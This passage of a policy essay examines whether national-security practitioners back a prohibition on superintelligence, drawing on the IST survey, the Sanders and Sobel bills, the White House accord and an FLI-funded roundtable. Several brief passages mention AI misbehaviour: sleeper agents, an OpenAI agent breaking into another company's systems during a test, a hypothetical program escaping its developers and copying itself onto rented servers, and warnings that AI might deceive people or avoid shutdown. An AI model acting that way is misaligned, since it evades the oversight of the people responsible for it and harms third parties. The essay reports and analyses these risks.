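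Hegseth was writing about how quickly the armed forces should adopt commercial AI models, so a person could agree with him and still want to prohibit superintelligence. But his methods leave little time for caution. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. By Jack Clark's estimate, checking a single model for sleeper agents would take all 30 days, unless the developer had finished the work before release. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

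Speed was already a priority at the Pentagon. Its new AI-acceleration strategy was the third such strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, after a run of safety failures at AI companies, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formal self-regulation. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's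 chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

The accord's title is misleading to anyone who has read FLI's statement. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so in official American usage the term now covers ordinary chatbots. The companies promised to check their systems, but not to refrain from building anything.

No government is known to have adopted the prohibition. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Bills that individual MPs introduce very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this one, though it is considering narrower measures on national-security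 risks.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced an American bill the same month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His bill, written with Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

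The bill also shows how hard it is to turn the statement into law. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower standard than the statement's. Some models already on sale arguably meet it, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any system that did.

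## Whether other national-security practitioners share the concern

The best evidence on what the four officials' colleagues think is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published in September 2026 with funding from FLI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Many respondents thought people could well lose control of AI within a decade, but respondents named hostile use of AI as a leading threat more often than loss of control. The survey had no question on whether superintelligence should be prohibited.

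Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors at the National Security Council, the rank Wolfsthal held. IST keeps the answers confidential, so any of the four officials may have taken part.

### Timing, control and catastrophe

The survey asked about "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, which would significantly surpass people in all of them. The description of ASI-like systems is close to the statement's definition of superintelligence. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median estimate of the gap between the two was five years, though twenty respondents said ASI-like systems would never arrive. A few rejected the terms as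 unhelpful for policy.

Respondents then estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but a quarter of respondents answered 75% or higher and another quarter answered 15% or lower. The answers clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents may actually have put the probability near 33%.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has described this result wrongly at least twice. In its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), it claimed that 33% of respondents expected the scenario to occur, when 33% was the median probability respondents gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control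 within ten years, although someone who gives an event a 33% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

Respondents also estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. A probability of at least 10% was chosen by 26% of respondents, and 40% chose at least 5%. A majority put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%.

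Loss of control and catastrophe could each happen without the other. A program might escape its developers, copy itself onto rented servers and mine cryptocurrency for years without killing anyone. Terrorists might use an obedient model to design a pandemic virus. The respondents evidently distinguished the two, since they gave catastrophe much lower odds even though it had until 2050 to happen. Many of them must think that a loss of control would probably not kill millions of people.

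The survey's most quoted figure compares respondents' estimates of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk they thought society should tolerate for the wealth and power that leading in AI would bring. The largest group, 35%, set that limit below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more and 24% were too uncertain to choose. Among those who gave a definite answer to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

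The 61% are people who think the chance of catastrophe is higher than society should accept. A retired colonel who put the chance at 2% and thought society should accept no more than 0.5% would be counted, even though she thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Her colleague who put it at 15% but would accept 20% would not be, although he expects far more danger. The figure would therefore rise if everyone became less tolerant of risk, even if nobody became more afraid.

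The 61% also represents only 34 people, less than a third of the sample, because just 56 respondents gave definite answers to both questions. Respondents chose ranges instead of exact numbers, and nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" twice could believe the risk was 2% and the acceptable limit 4%. That leaves 25 people who clearly thought the danger exceeded what society should accept. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili tied the result to loss of control, but the question covered AI-caused catastrophes of any kind.

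Concern may have grown since the survey closed. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Tkeshelashvili was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the answers.

### Threats and red lines

When asked to rank the top three threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, with 39% each. Gradually ceding agency is the closest of these threats to loss of control, but it refers more to people handing over decisions than to an AI system escaping.

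The practitioners ranked AI in the wrong hands as a greater concern than AI that nobody could control, though Beall fears both. A prohibition on superintelligence would do little to prevent near-term misuse, because an attacker can get help from a much weaker model. Of the 25 respondents who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons or would do so within three years.

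Respondents' complaints about the government also mostly concerned present problems. In the survey, 59% named slow responses to AI-driven threats among the biggest gaps in America's defences, and 48% named inadequate legal frameworks. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, led its coverage with these two complaints.

The survey found strong support for some red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be forbidden whatever their benefits. Of those surveyed, 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command and communications autonomously. Smaller majorities would stop AI from starting military action that could lead to war between states (70%), running cyber operations on its own (67%) or escalating a military operation on its own (65%). Support was weakest for bans on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56%) and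 on AI in mass surveillance (52%).

All seven red lines restrict what people may let AI do, whereas the statement would forbid building superintelligence. An ordinary model could cross any of the red lines if a government connected it to the wrong equipment, and a superintelligence that stayed in a laboratory might cross none. Someone could therefore support every red line and reject the statement, or agree with the statement and still want autonomous weapons.

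### What respondents would do about it

Asked about speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents chose "balanced", 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. In a foreword to the survey, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, described this balance as tilted toward caution. Safety led speed by three percentage points, or about three people. The gap was larger among those with strong preferences, with 12% of all respondents strongly prioritising safety and 2% speed.

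In the question closest to the statement's subject, respondents chose which kind of AI system to prioritise, and only 10% picked systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. A superintelligence would be general-purpose by definition and probably autonomous too. But respondents who chose not to prioritise such systems may not want to ban them.

Most respondents (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. This is some evidence that practitioners are open to treaties about AI, though again the question was about weapons and not about how capable AI should become. But respondents rated international coordination, which a worldwide prohibition would need a great deal of, as the least effective of the listed measures for reducing catastrophic risk, well behind testing models.

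Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention the statement only as background to their discussion of red lines. They list it alongside a 2025 call for binding international red lines and an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, and conclude that different communities seem to be converging on the need for such limits. None of the survey questions they report is about prohibiting superintelligence or pausing work on it, so the survey can't show whether practitioners support or oppose a prohibition. This gap is surprising because FLI had asked the general public similar questions in its poll the previous autumn.

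### Who answered

IST's sample was not random. It sent 350 invitations to professional contacts and people they suggested, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Just under a third completed it. Of those, 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The survey therefore mostly covers people in national security who work on AI, and is much weaker evidence of what others in the field think, such as tank commanders or analysts of Iranian oil exports.

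According to the study's appendix on limitations, the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and share IST's interest in its risks. But Shanahan and Reiner wrote in the foreword that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". Sample size can't ensure that, because inviting ten times as many people from the same address books would only have given IST a more precise measurement of the same unusual group.

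FLI's involvement is another reason to interpret the survey carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and FLI announced the project together on 14 October 2025, eight days before FLI published the statement. In the announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), FLI's lead on AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, said the survey would capture how professionals "view the dangers of advanced AI". The finished questionnaire also asked about AI's benefits for defence, intelligence and medicine. There is no sign that FLI shaped the answers, and some are awkward for it, such as the low odds that most respondents gave to extinction. At the launch, Chaudhry asked policymakers to help poorly funded cyber defenders, talk to China in detail and use the executive powers they already have, but he did not argue for a prohibition.

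The appendix lists smaller problems too. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top, and 16 people answered in interviews, where they may have wanted to sound responsible. The forecasts are also rough, since 17 respondents gave inconsistent dates, such as an earlier year for a 90% chance of AGI than for a 50% chance. The researchers kept only the central estimates from these respondents.

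### The roundtable at the Capitol

On 18 September 2025, five weeks before it published the statement, FLI funded a discussion of AGI in the US Capitol and co-hosted it with the Federation of American Scientists, where Wolfsthal runs the global risk programme. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the event. About 80 people came from government, security institutions, universities, industry and civil society, including two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers cannot separate the security officials' views from everyone else's.

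Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could seriously threaten national security and global stability, but disagreed about when AGI would arrive and what the term meant. Several speakers warned that systems built to pursue goals might deceive people or avoid being shut down. Participants were sceptical of a government "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. They also doubted that China was racing to build it, because the Chinese government seemed more interested in spreading existing AI through its economy. If they were right about China, American restraint would be less risky than many opponents of a prohibition suppose.

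The Federation drew six policy options from the discussion:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, and identify warning signs
- build the government's own capacity to test models
- run war games and prepare plans for emergencies, including loss of control
- set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents
- create a central office to coordinate the government's response
- work more closely with allies

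A prohibition is not among the six actions. This is only weak evidence that participants would have opposed one, because the organisers had asked for "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking however AI develops. A prohibition could hardly qualify, since it would give up large benefits if superintelligence turned out to be safe. The Federation also noted that participants had not necessarily endorsed any of the six. The Federation's emphasis had not changed by May 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced the end of its joint project with FLI. Its chief science officer, Jedidah Isler, wanted to begin by building "government capacity, coordination, and translation infrastructure".

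### Surveys without FLI

Two studies in which FLI had no apparent role provide a partial check. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. For each opinion they subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. On whether AI is dangerous, the cadets scored 36 and the public 16. The cadets were also keener on AI, scoring 80 against 62 on whether it is exciting. (The report in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) treated some of these scores as plain percentages of people.)

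So future officers can both worry about AI and want to use it, much as Beall does. The comparison with the public is less reliable, because the public answered the survey in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Kahn and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, but three years of news about AI could have made anyone both more worried and more excited. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, also told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military.

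*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment with more senior officers, at the Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, Lushenko asked them about AI systems for strategic decision-making, varying features such as how much control humans kept and who regulated the systems. The officers trusted AI more when humans kept some control, and also when it was under international oversight. They seem to have had more faith in international rules than IST's respondents did, but they were judging tools for advising commanders, and neither they nor the cadets were asked about superintelligence.
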